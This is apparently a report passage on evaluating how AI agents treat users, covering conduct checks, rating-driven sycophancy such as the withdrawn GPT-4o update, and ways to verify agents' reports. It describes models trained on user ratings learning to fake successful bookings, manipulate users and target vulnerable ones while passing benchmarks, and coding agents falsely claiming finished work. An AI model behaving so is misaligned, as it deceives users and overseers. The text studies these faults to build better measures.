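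Even so, asking people about eight feelings would probably produce far fewer than eight distinct measurements. Many of the distinctions on the list are finer than those in GAUGE. A customer annoyed about a fee may rate explanation, truthfulness and control low without thinking about each separately.

Such high correlations might arise because a general impression influences every answer (a halo effect), or because agents that do one thing well usually do the others well too. In the second case, checks of conduct would also correlate, but they wouldn't be redundant.

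Suppose an evaluator checks 100 conversations for two faults, giving a false report and acting without approval. Each fault occurs in 20 conversations, and 15 conversations contain both. The correlation between the faults is about 0.69, which is within GAUGE's range. But a developer who checked only for false reports would miss five conversations in which the agent acted without approval. Teaching the agent to report its actions truthfully wouldn't stop it from acting without approval, either.

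The two checks are distinct because they use different evidence. For a false report, the evaluator compares the agent's message with the database. For an unauthorised action, the evaluator looks for a prior approval. A reader's good impression of the agent can't change either result. By contrast, all five GAUGE ratings came from the same people's impressions of the same conversation.

There is some evidence that models can do well on one kind of conduct and poorly on another. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, Anthropic's models scored highest overall and on leaving major decisions to the user (59.5%), but lowest on respecting unusual priorities (25.1%). These results aren't directly comparable with GAUGE's, because Sturgeon and colleagues used a different set of messages for each behaviour and compared developers rather than conversations.

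Anthropic's audit allows a closer comparison because the same judge scores the same transcripts on many metrics. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than Mythos 5 but was less warm and more inclined to moralise. If the judge's scores reflected only a general impression, one measure would be unlikely to improve while the others declined. However, Anthropic doesn't report how strongly the metrics correlate across individual conversations, so they may still overlap a lot.

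Conduct checks can also be subject to the halo effect, because a model judge asked "Was the agent respectful?" may answer from a general impression of the transcript. The check needs to specify what counts as disrespect, such as blaming the customer for not knowing a rule, and the judge needs the relevant evidence. In GAUGE, the judge given only the conversation had an AUC of 0.49 for task success, compared with 0.73 for the policy-aware judge. The two judges also had different instructions, so access to evidence may not explain the whole difference.

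People can also disagree about conduct. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies for faults. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. GAUGE's three readers agreed much more closely about their impressions, at 0.76 to 0.83. The studies used different people and material, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that conduct is always easier to judge than feelings. Conduct is easier to judge when a record can settle the question, as with a false report. Manner will probably remain the hardest dimension to check this way.

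### A refund correctly refused

A refusal is a useful test of the list because a user who is treated well may still be unhappy. Suppose an airline refunds its cheapest tickets only if it cancels or substantially changes the flight. If a customer cancels because her plans have changed and asks for her money back, the agent should refuse.

Two invented agents do so:

| Dimension | Agent A | Agent B |
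|---|---|---|
| Request as made | Answers a question about changing flights | Answers her question about a refund |
| Effort imposed | Asks for her booking reference three times | Asks once |
| Voice and control | Ends the chat when she objects | Listens to her objection and checks whether an exception applies |
| Explanation | Says only that she isn't eligible | Names the rule and explains why it applies to her ticket |
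| Truthful account | Says her refund is "being processed" | Says that she won't receive a refund |
| Respectful manner | Tells her she should have read the conditions | Refuses without blaming her |
| Owning and repairing errors | Misreads her travel date and ignores her correction | Misreads the date, admits it and checks the rule again |
| Access to a person | Offers none | Offers an employee who can review the decision |

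Neither agent changes the database, so a checker that looks only at the database would pass both. The two agents score differently on every dimension of the conduct checks.

The customer's rating might not distinguish between the two agents. She wanted her money, and in the complaint research, ratings mostly reflected the outcome, so she could give either agent one star. Agent A could even get the higher rating if she believes her refund is on its way and rates the chat before finding out otherwise.

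The customer's unhappiness therefore doesn't by itself show that Agent B treated her badly. An evaluator who lowered its score because of her rating would be penalising it for the airline's policy. But Agent B's conduct still helps her, because she knows not to wait for the money, understands which rule to challenge, and can ask someone to review the decision. Agent A's customer may miss the deadline for an appeal while she waits for a refund that isn't coming.

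An agent can easily appear to pass some of these checks without really doing so. Agent B's willingness to hear an objection matters little if nothing the customer says could change the result. An evaluator could test this by giving it a second customer whose flight the airline had moved by eight hours and seeing whether it grants the refund. Similarly, an employee who can only repeat the refusal doesn't give the customer a real review.

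The list also can't show whether the airline's policy is fair. If the policy were unreasonable or unlawful, Agent B could explain it clearly, apply it politely and still help the airline keep money it owed the customer. Judging the policy requires a separate assessment of the company.

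## What happens when a satisfaction score becomes the target

An airline that trains its next agent to earn high ratings could end up with one that falsely reassures everybody, like Agent A in the refund example.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them to control the economy. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later, broader form: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

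Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between quality (Q) and flattery (F). Users give it a score of Q + 2F, but their real benefit is Q − F, because flattery leaves them worse informed:

| Quality | Flattery | Score | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Each unit moved from quality to flattery raises the score by 1 and lowers the benefit by 2. Training for the highest score therefore produces pure flattery, which scores 20 points and leaves users 10 points worse off than if they had never used the agent.

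The score could still have looked like a good measure beforehand. Suppose three agents each spend one unit on flattery and 3, 6 or 9 units on quality. Their scores are 5, 8 and 11 and their benefits are 2, 5 and 8, so score and benefit correlate perfectly. A company that checked its survey against these agents would find nothing wrong with it, because the agents differ only in quality. The correlation no longer holds when training starts to vary the flattery.

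The result depends on how much users reward flattery. If the score were Q + 0.5F, the agent would do best by putting all its effort into quality. With any formula that predicts satisfaction, the result likewise depends on what the formula rewards. In the Copilot study, the fitted formula gave higher scores to shorter responses and left out task success, so an agent trained to maximise it would not score any higher for completing the task correctly.

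In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. For example, a school may want a teacher both to prepare pupils for tests and to encourage their curiosity. If she finds an hour of either equally tiring and earns a bonus only for test scores, even a small bonus gives her a reason to spend all her time on the tests. If she would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the school may do better to pay her a fixed salary. The problem is smaller if the tasks support each other, for instance if curious pupils also do better on tests.

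Rewarding an AI agent strongly for user ratings can do harm even if the ratings are accurate about what they cover. A developer can't simply remove the incentive, as an employer can by paying a fixed salary, so something else in the agent's training has to reward whatever the ratings leave out.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

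OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't separate their effects, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

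Before release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users and got good results. It looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used the model. But the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up, so the test was a poor way to find out whether those ratings had become misleading.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because users had rated it well. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over problems such as deception, even when user tests look good.

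In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret following the model's advice, but it would help less if the model had permanently persuaded them, because they would still be satisfied a year later.

*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. But giving up the data entirely would mean losing a signal that OpenAI found useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

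### Training on nothing but user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extreme case, in which user ratings were the only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones and repeated the training.

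In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the agent could see. Users tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as wanting to take drugs. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still identify those users when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

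An evaluator could easily miss the problem when reading a random sample of these conversations or running standard tests. After training in which such users made up 2% of all users, the model scored the same as before on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, which could make the model look safer than it was.

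Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and in the booking setting honesty rarely got a good rating because the tool had failed. The experiments therefore show that models can learn in training to find and exploit flaws in ratings, but not how common those flaws are among real users. Real users might plausibly rate honesty about a failed booking lower, though. In PersonaCUABench, agents that misreported a failure also got higher ratings at delivery than agents that admitted it, although those users were simulated too.

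### What real users reward

Research on personal advice gives better evidence about real people's ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

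The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots, both based on GPT-4o. One endorsed the participant's actions and the other disapproved of them. After eight rounds of conversation, participants answered questions on seven-point scales:

| | Difference with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of its responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
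| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that endorsed their behaviour than to the one that didn't, even though the endorsing chatbot made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. A company comparing the two on ratings, or on whether users planned to return, would choose the endorsing one.

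Neither chatbot in the comparison was neutral, which is an important limitation. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. Some participants had presumably behaved reasonably, and they had good reason to give it a low rating. The study shows that people prefer agreement to blanket disapproval, not that they prefer flattery to a careful answer, so it can't be used to set the weight on flattery in the worked example.

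In another of these experiments, some people thought the reply came from a human and others thought it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI rated the source lower, but its agreement influenced both groups to a similar degree. Flattery can therefore affect people even when they have little trust in its source.

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated in ordinary use between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic partner.

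All three kinds of conversation got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user saying that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". Among conversations with these signs, the share of thumbs-up was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

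As with Copilot's wrong answers, people may rate an AI lower only for harm they have noticed. The data can't confirm this, because each user rated only the conversation they had. Someone who wants Claude to settle an argument may also be easier to please than someone fixing a program. Severe cases were rare in Claude's general traffic, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

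The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores responses during training as a stand-in for people's preferences. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 prompts that invited it to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest had little effect on this behaviour. A broader target than thumbs ratings may therefore remove most of the reward for taking over users' decisions, but in this test it didn't discourage the behaviour.

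### Patient satisfaction and the risk of death

Hospitals and doctors faced a similar problem before AI developers did. US health plans used patient surveys to judge doctors and set part of their pay, and critics worried that doctors would give patients unnecessary treatment to please them.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence for this worry. The study used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers followed 36,428 of these patients for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died.

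"The Cost of Satisfaction" compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, illness and earlier use of care. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). In the following year, they spent 8.8% more on health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs.

Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors might please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that carry risks but bring little benefit. Another possibility is that very ill patients depend on their doctors more and so appreciate them more. To test this, the researchers excluded patients with both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases. The difference in risk grew to 44%, which is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. But because the study didn't record whether the treatment was unnecessary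 or whether anyone's pay depended on the ratings, it can't show that making satisfaction a target harmed patients.

Other researchers soon questioned the result. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, argued that the study's methods could have produced it. Several of the original researchers returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They studied 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within the two-year survey period. The result depended on what they adjusted for:

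| Adjustments | Odds of death, most satisfied quarter compared with least | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| Also self-reported health | 1.57 | 1.25 to 1.98 |
| Also smoking, chronic illness and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26 to 2.02 |

Satisfied patients were more likely to die only when the researchers compared them with dissatisfied patients who reported similar health. That comparison may be misleading, because cheerful people may rate both their doctors and their own health generously. If so, a satisfied patient who reports "good" health may be sicker than a dissatisfied one who gives the same answer. Jerant and colleagues also found the link only in women, which unnecessary treatment doesn't easily explain unless women receive more of it or are harmed more by it.

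Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) tested the proposed cause more directly in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. They measured how often patients of 100,743 primary care doctors and other clinicians received eight low-value services, such as scans for uncomplicated headaches. The ratings came from a separate sample of the same clinicians' patients, so a link between low-value care and ratings couldn't arise just because individual patients liked both tests and doctors.

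Patients whose clinicians provided more low-value care didn't give meaningfully better ratings. Average ratings differed by at most 0.058 points out of 10 between groups, except for waiting times, which were rated 0.448 points worse where patients received the most low-value care. The study covered older and disabled people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, and the eight services it examined didn't include opioid painkillers. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that unnecessary care reliably leads to higher ratings.

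### The pain questions

The most prominent dispute about paying for satisfaction was over opioids. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* explains that Medicare pays hospitals more for higher scores on a national patient survey. The survey used to ask patients how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Critics argued that this pressured hospitals to prescribe opioids during an addiction epidemic.

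The government removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in the 2018 fiscal year. It said it knew of no studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing, so the decision was a precaution and doesn't prove that the questions had done harm. At first, hospitals kept asking about pain, but their payments no longer depended on the answers. The government then replaced the questions with ones about how staff talked to patients about pain, and it dropped those too in 2019.

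After the first change, the score was no longer a target but was still measured, so hospitals could still learn which patients were suffering. When the questions were dropped entirely, any remaining pressure was gone, but hospitals also lost that information.

### Four different faults

A rating can mislead in several ways once someone has a reason to raise it:

| Fault | Example with an airline's agent | What would address it |
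|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets surveyed | It asks for a rating only after chats that went smoothly | The airline picks customers at random |
| Influencing the rater | It flatters customers or begs for five stars | Someone checks its conduct |
| Improving appearance over substance | It says a refund has gone through when it hasn't | Someone checks the payment record |
| Neglecting what isn't scored | It never mentions the deadline for an appeal | The airline measures this separately or rewards ratings less |

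An agent can raise its satisfaction score without changing the service by choosing which customers to survey. Suppose 60 out of 100 customers are satisfied. If the agent asks 50 of the satisfied customers and 10 of the others for a rating, and all of them answer honestly, the airline will see 83% satisfaction. Surveying customers at random would bring the figure back to about 60%, but it wouldn't correct for ratings inflated by false refund messages, because randomly chosen customers would believe those messages too.

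Checking the payment record would catch the false refund messages but not the flattery. In the advice experiments, the endorsing chatbot didn't need to say anything false about the world to make people surer of themselves. Asking for a second rating a week later would also help catch false refund messages, since customers could check their bank accounts by then, but it might not help with flattery they still believed.

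Neglect is the easiest of these faults to overlook because the agent doesn't have to deceive anyone. Critics of the pain questions feared that hospitals would relieve pain but neglect addiction, which the survey didn't ask about. More honest answers from patients wouldn't have fixed this neglect.

These faults can also occur together. In the booking experiment, the false confirmation made the result look better than it was, while the doubts about visiting New York influenced what the user wanted. A developer who saw only that ratings had risen couldn't tell which had happened.

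### Why not rely on a checker instead

Goodhart's law also applies if a company responds by ignoring users' opinions and rewarding only verified task success. An agent trained to pass τ-bench's check for required text could learn to list every amount that might be relevant. The response would pass, but the customer would not know which figures were hers.

Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the agent from learning to claim false successes, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, which GPT-4o mini often failed to recognise as harmful. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in many of the tests, but no version of it worked reliably.

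A checker also can't assess everything that matters to the user. Only the customer can say whether an explanation made sense to her or whether she would have preferred a later flight. The checker in the job-offer example missed a condition the user had set.

Health care also offers evidence that satisfaction and quality often go together. In their review of the research, *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) found that better patient experiences were associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and patients who followed medical advice more closely. The surgical primer also describes research in which Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient in the 30 days after major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings. These findings are also associations, so they don't show that raising ratings would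 improve care, but they are evidence against the claim that pleasing patients generally means treating them badly.

The risk depends on what a company does with the ratings. Using low ratings to find conversations worth investigating doesn't reward the agent for flattery. If the company uses ratings to decide which version to release, it favours whichever version flatters more, as OpenAI found. Training directly on ratings creates the most pressure towards flattery, because it can involve sampling thousands of responses and reinforcing whichever ones users rate highly. Even a company that only investigates low ratings would need some other way to find customers like Agent A's.

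## Ways to measure how users are treated that are hard to game

In the refund example, Agent A told the customer that her refund was "being processed" when it had refused her request. The airline can find customers who were misled this way without asking them anything, by comparing what the agent told them with the payment record.

### Comparing the agent's report with the record

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) reduce this comparison to two yes-or-no questions. Does the record show that the agent completed the task as required? Does the agent claim or strongly imply in its final report that it did?

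| | Agent claims completion | Agent doesn't claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Record supports completion | Faithful | Understated |
| Record doesn't support completion | Unfaithful | Faithful |

An agent can pass this check by admitting that it failed, so the check measures something other than task success. Xu and colleagues don't cover reports that understate what the agent did, but these can also harm customers. A customer who doesn't know that the agent has changed her flight might book a second one.

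For Agent A, the questions have to be about the refund rather than the whole task. Refusing was the correct action, so the record would show a completed task and the false message would pass the check. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for risky behaviour by agents, has a rule that works for single actions. Under this rule, an agent makes a false report if it reports success after a tool returns a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome. For example, the report is false if three of five files upload and the agent says all five did.

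The evaluator should check the final state as well as the list of actions, because an action can be logged as completed even if its result is wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents built and edited other agents, makes this point, and its results show that evaluators should check reports of completed work first. Nine of the builders' reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the builder claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted it.

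Checks like these would find many problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting. A check that only confirmed the agent had edited the code would have passed this report.

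Users' complaints reveal less because users can only report what they notice. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found out later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged. In that paper, 10.3% of the failures that users reported involved an agent misstating what it had done. This is a share of failures, not of all reports, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37%.

A model judge can compare an agent's reports with the records of its work if it has specific instructions. Yang and colleagues gave 419 reports and the records behind them to GPT-6 Astra. With guidance on which kinds of claim to check, it scored 93% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. When they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 percentage points lower. They also cite evidence that confident closing language can sway model judges,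 so the judge needs records that the agent can't write or edit.

Checking an agent's statements against the record catches false reassurance, but the agent can evade the check by being vague. "I've dealt with your refund request" is hard to contradict and tells the customer almost nothing. The evaluator can require a clear answer to what the customer needs to know, such as whether the agent sent the money, and count a missing answer as a fault, though this still won't catch flattery.

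### Whether the agent stopped when asked

An evaluator can also use the log to check whether an agent stopped when asked. They note when the user's message reached the agent, then list every later action that changed something, such as a payment or an email. Each one is a violation unless the user told the agent to resume or the action only reversed earlier work. A payment sent a second before the message arrived isn't a violation, but the agent should tell the user it went through.

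An agent could pass this check by acting before the user can object, for example by charging the card before she has read the fee. The evaluator therefore also needs to check that the agent got approval before paying. An agent could also pass by giving up whenever a user hesitates. To catch this, some test users should ask something like "wait, does that include my bag?", which the agent should answer without abandoning the booking.

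### Asking again and counting who comes back

A customer who rates an agent at the end of a chat may be wrong about the outcome. The company can show her the verified outcome and ask her to rate the agent again, as PersonaCUABench did with simulated users. Suppose Agent A's customer gives 4 stars when the chat ends and 1 star after learning that the airline has no refund on record. Agent B's customer already knew that she wouldn't get her money, so she gives 2 stars both times. The three-star drop suggests that Agent A didn't tell its customer something it should have.

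The airline shouldn't reward agents for small drops between the first and second ratings, because an agent that annoys customers from the start would have small drops too. It would do better to investigate conversations with large drops and use the second rating as its satisfaction score. Some customers may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. To find out how many, the airline can ask a random half of its customers only once, after they have seen the outcome.

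Some outcomes take longer to appear. A customer who is sent the wrong size of shirt finds out when it arrives, so the shop should send its follow-up survey after delivery. By then, fewer people will answer, and some will have forgotten the chat and will rate the shop as a whole. A late survey therefore measures overall satisfaction better than transaction satisfaction.

A company can measure repeat contacts without a survey by counting how many customers come back about the same problem within, say, two weeks. Yang and colleagues measured something similar inside coding sessions. After a developer challenged an agent's false or unsupported claim, the developer needed another 4.3 turns on average to sort it out. About 40% of developers' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. They could trace this extra work only because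 the developers had noticed the problem.

Repeat contacts have the same weakness. Suppose two agents each fail 20 out of 100 customers. One tells customers when it has failed, and 12 of the 20 come back within two weeks. The other says it has solved the problem, and only 4 come back in the same period. The second agent's repeat-contact rate is 4% instead of 12% because most of the customers it failed don't know they need to return. Hiding the contact button would also lower the rate. The company should therefore compare the number of customers who came back with the number whose problems are still unsolved in its records.

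### Choosing whom to ask

If the agent controls when a satisfaction survey appears, it can show it only to customers who seem happy. The company can prevent this by having a separate system pick customers at random before their chats begin. That system should hide its picks from the agent, which could otherwise treat those customers better than the rest.

Even when customers are chosen at random, differences in who responds can still skew the result. Suppose the airline surveys 200 customers, 120 of them satisfied and 80 dissatisfied. If half of the satisfied customers and a quarter of the dissatisfied ones respond, the airline gets 60 good ratings and 20 bad ones. It will report 75% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%.

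It can at least work out how wrong that figure might be. If all 120 people who didn't respond were dissatisfied, satisfaction among the 200 would be 30%. If they were all satisfied, it would be 90%. The gap between these limits always equals the share who didn't respond, here 60%. Surveying another thousand customers with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it, but persuading more of the original 200 to answer would.

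### Filling in missing ratings with predictions

For PULSE, Chen and colleagues had ratings for only about 5% of OpenHands sessions, so they trained a model to predict the rest. They then used the real ratings to correct its predictions:

Estimate = Y + λ × (F_unrated − F_rated)

Y is the average real rating. F_rated is the model's average prediction for the sessions that users rated, and F_unrated is its average prediction for the sessions they didn't rate. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the predictions affect the estimate. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average real rating.

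Suppose λ is 1, users gave an average of 4.1, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for those same sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones:

4.1 + 1 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 3.9

The model's predictions were 0.1 too low where users had given ratings, so the estimate for the unrated sessions becomes 3.8 + 0.1 = 3.9. This works even if the model is inaccurate, because the real ratings correct its average error. In practice, PULSE chooses the weight on the predictions, λ, that should make the estimate most precise, so poor predictions have little influence.

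Chen and colleagues report that this narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40% on average, which is hard to reconcile with their model's accuracy. With the best choice of λ, predictions that have a correlation of r with real ratings can narrow an interval by at most 1 − √(1 − r²). Their model's correlation was 0.29, which allows a reduction of only about 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model had trained on some of the ratings used to correct it, which would make its errors look too small. The discrepancy is another reason to be cautious about users' apparent preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

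PULSE also doesn't correct for who chooses to rate. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, so that the model makes the same average error on both. Suppose its predictions are 0.1 too low for people who leave ratings but 0.5 too high for people who don't. If the 95% who didn't rate would have given 3.3 on average, the true average for everyone would also be about 3.3. The formula would still return 3.9, and adding more sessions would make the company more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

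Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features and found them similar, except in the number of user messages. But those features explain less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Users with similar sessions could still differ in how satisfied they were, and that could affect whether they left a rating.

Self-selection is less of a problem when a company compares two agents, provided that the same kinds of users rate both. It is more of a problem if one agent makes unhappy users leave before they see the survey. The formula works better when combined with random selection. The company could phone 200 randomly chosen users, get answers from nearly all of them, and use those answers to correct the formula's predictions for everyone else.

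### Keeping measures out of training

A developer can also keep some measures out of training. For example, it might train an agent on one set of customer scenarios and test it on others, with different simulated users, a different judge and differently worded questions. This stops training from directly rewarding the agent for exploiting the test's flaws. It works only if the test really differs from what training rewarded, unlike OpenAI's user tests of the GPT-4o update.

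Held-out measures can still influence an agent if a developer uses them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of an agent would each pass 70% of conduct checks in the long run. If the developer tests each on 100 conversations, the top score will be about 79% by chance alone, and choosing the version that got it won't improve the agent's conduct. If the versions do differ, and the test over-rewards flattery, repeated selection will gradually favour flattery even though no version was trained on the test.

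This is a good objection to trusting a held-out score indefinitely, but choosing between versions leaks information about the test much more slowly than training on it directly. Choosing one of 20 versions reveals at most about 4.3 bits about the test (log₂ 20), where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Training can use thousands of scores. The developer can slow the leak further by running the test less often and seeing only whether a version passed. It should also test the chosen version once more on conversations that were not used to choose it. In the example, that score would fall back to about 70%.

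Replacing only some of the scenarios each round helps to detect a leak, because agents can then be compared on old and new ones. If earlier agents found both sets equally hard, but the latest one passes 95% of the old scenarios and 80% of the new, its developer has probably adapted it to the old ones. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend rechecking a judge against verified success whenever the judge, the simulated users or the range of agents changes, and whenever the candidates are nearly equal.

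### Testing a measure with planted agents

Before relying on a measure, an evaluator can test it on agents with known faults. To find out whether a score separates treatment from results, the evaluator needs four agents, because a warm agent that succeeds and a curt one that fails would differ in both ways at once. Here are invented results for two scores out of 7:

| Planted agent | Manner score | General quality score |
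|---|---|---|
| Warm, succeeds | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Warm, fails | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Curt, succeeds | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Curt, fails | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Warm agents average about 3 points more than curt ones on the manner score, while success at the task adds only 0.15. The manner score is therefore almost unaffected by success, as it should be. On the general quality score, warmth adds 2.4 points and success adds 0.9, so a company that chose agents by general quality would prefer a warm agent that fails to a curt one that succeeds.

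The evaluator also has to decide what each measure should detect. For example, a check for disrespect should pass an agent that is curt but polite. To test a check for false reports, the evaluator would run it on one agent that admits its failures and another that hides them.

Bodhwani and colleagues set a precedent with their deliberately degraded agents. The 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier had the same instructions and tools, and differed only in settings such as how long their outputs could be and how many steps they could take. The four impaired ones had limits severe enough to make most tasks impossible:

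| Configuration | Tasks completed | Policy-aware judge | Shopper model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight working ones (range) | 62–68% | 4.1–4.5 | 4.3–4.9 | 3.2–4.7 |
| Outputs of at most 96 tokens (word fragments) | 20% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| At most 6 steps | 0% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| At most 48 tokens, stops at the first error | 0% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| At most 72 tokens and 12 steps | 2% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

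The policy-aware judge scored all four planted agents below every working configuration. The shopper model gave the six-step agent, which never completed a task, the joint highest score of all 12. A company might not have discovered this without the planted agents.

These four agents can show whether a score detects failure, but not whether it detects bad treatment, because none of them was designed to be rude. All four also fail in a similar way, by running out of room. In this set, a free check of whether each conversation ended normally correlated with success slightly better than the paid judge did (0.87 versus 0.80). Among the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of failed conversations ended normally, so the check's correlation fell to 0.51, while the judge's was 0.94. Planted faults therefore need to resemble those of real agents.

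Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, did the same with simulated users. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and planted ten faults in the simulated users, such as a wrong goal or an instruction to approve broken work. Three published sets of measures for judging simulated users caught only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were higher for the simulated users who approved broken work than for the unmodified ones.

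The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but they designed these after finding the gaps in the others, which makes this a weaker test. A fault can also improve a score by cancelling out another fault. When the researchers cut conversations short, scores for realistic group behaviour went up because the unmodified simulated users had been talking more than real people do.

How well a measure detects a planted fault also depends on how common the fault is. In some tests, Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to favour one agent. Their best measure almost always detected this fault when it was in every replay they had set aside for altering (AUC 0.99), but did little better than chance when it was in only a tenth of them (0.55). In the therapy experiment described earlier, the chatbot learned to harm 2% of users, so evaluators should also plant faults at rates that low.

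### How well simulated users and model judges stand in for people

Many of these tests need someone to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 human participants with 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated users.

The simulated users made the agent's job easier by being polite and giving complete information. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages contained polite words such as "please", compared with 15% of people's messages. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three turns.

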